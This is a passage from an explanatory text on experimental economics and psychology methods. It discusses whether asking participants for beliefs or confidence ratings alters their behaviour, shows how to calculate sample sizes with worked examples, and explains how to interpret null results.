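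A researcher who mainly wants to leave the test undisturbed has some reason to ask about likelihood rather than confidence, but the evidence is limited. The effects of the two wordings did not differ significantly (p = 0.24). The researchers also excluded 41 of the 162 people in the second experiment for getting two or fewer answers right, which could have changed the result if ratings affect scores. Ratings also matched people's actual performance less closely with "likely" than with "confident".

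Confidence ratings may also affect quiz answers less than answers on reasoning tests. The review cites a study in which the ratings had no effect on answers to general-knowledge questions. In simple tasks such as judging what is on a screen, the ratings tend to slow people down but have little or no effect on accuracy. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* reports that ratings given after the answer affected neither speed nor accuracy. *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression*, a more recent study, still describes the evidence on the direction and size of the effect as limited and inconsistent.

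### How many participants the test needs

Before collecting data, the researcher should decide on the smallest change in behaviour that would matter. Call it d, and let s be the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies from person to person. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, using the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

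n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d² = 15.7 s²/d²

people. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

If scores on a 20-question quiz have a standard deviation of 4 and the smallest change that matters is one correct answer, each group needs 15.7 × 16 = 251.2, rounded up to 252 people, or 756 across the three groups. If the smallest change that matters is two correct answers, 63 people per group are enough. Testing both the effect of asking and the effect of paying gives two chances of a false alarm. A researcher who wants to account for this could test each effect at the 2.5 percent level, which raises the number needed per group from 252 to 305.

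Researchers can greatly reduce the number of people needed by giving everyone a similar quiz before they hear anything about a belief question, then adjusting for how good each person is. If the two quiz scores have a correlation of 0.7, this removes 49 percent of the variance, so the study needs 129 people per group instead of 252.

In a game with fixed groups, s has to measure the variation between groups, because members influence one another. Suppose the standard deviation of average contributions between groups is 5 tokens. Detecting a change of 3 tokens then takes 44 groups per condition, or 528 people for three conditions with groups of four. Gächter and Renner's 51 groups would make 17 per condition if divided equally. With the same standard deviation, 17 groups per condition give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 4.8 tokens, nearly a quarter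 of what each person can give. Studies with too few groups miss many real effects and tend to overestimate those they detect, because only large estimates reach significance. This may account for some of the disagreement about public goods games.

Looking for a specific kind of gaming can require fewer participants than comparing average scores. Suppose 2 percent of participants keep picking obviously wrong answers out of carelessness, and the payment would raise the share who keep picking them to 10 percent. A researcher who counts these people needs about 135 participants per group to detect the increase. If each additional person who picks wrong answers loses 12 points, the average score falls by only 0.96 points, and detecting that would require more than 270 participants per group.

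The choice of task can matter even more than the number of people. Rutström and Wilcox simulated their game before running it, with 40 pairs per condition. In one condition the simulated players learned from beliefs about their partner, and in the other they repeated what had paid well. A standard test detected the difference in row players' late choices 85 percent of the time with the $3.80 prize, but only 11 percent of the time when the prize was cut to 40 cents. In ordinary matching pennies, where all prizes are equal, the figure was 5 percent, which is the rate of false alarms, so the test could not reveal even a complete change in how players learned.

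A researcher who can't properly test whether belief questions change behaviour can put those questions to different people. *One Step at a Time*, a 2020 study of how groups learn to coordinate, left belief questions out of its main experiment because they might have affected the results, and reports a separate experiment in which 24 people stated their beliefs. This protects the main results but doesn't reveal the beliefs of the people who produced them. The separate experiment also couldn't rule out that participants had made their choices for other reasons and then stated beliefs that justified them.

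### How to read a null result

"No significant difference" can mean that the effect is small or that the study was too small to measure it. A confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, shows which. Suppose paid participants score 0.2 points higher than unpaid ones on the quiz, with a standard deviation of 4. With 252 people in each group, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the researcher can rule out a change as large as one correct answer in either direction. With groups of 28 and 26, as in Nyarko and Schotter's study, it would run from −1.9 to 2.3, so the payment could have lowered scores by nearly two answers or raised them by more than two.

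The average effect can also be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Confidence ratings seem to help some people and harm others, and the chance to hedge changed players' choices in the Copenhagen game in opposite directions. The effect Rutström and Wilcox found disappeared when averaged over all rounds. Researchers should therefore decide which subgroups and rounds matter before seeing the data. But testing whether an effect differs between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as testing for an average effect of the same size.

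Even if nobody in a study games the payment, some people still might. When none of 100 paid participants picks the obviously wrong answers, the true share of people who would do so could still be about 3 percent. A null result with a 10-cent prize is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a $5 prize, and people who see their earnings after each round may discover a strategy that first-time participants missed.

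A researcher can make the test harder to pass by explaining the profitable strategy to an additional group. If that group uses it and the ordinary paid group doesn't, the ordinary participants probably hadn't noticed it, and the design is safe only until they do. If people who fully understand the strategy still do their best on the quiz, the researcher has much better evidence that the payment won't change quiz answers.
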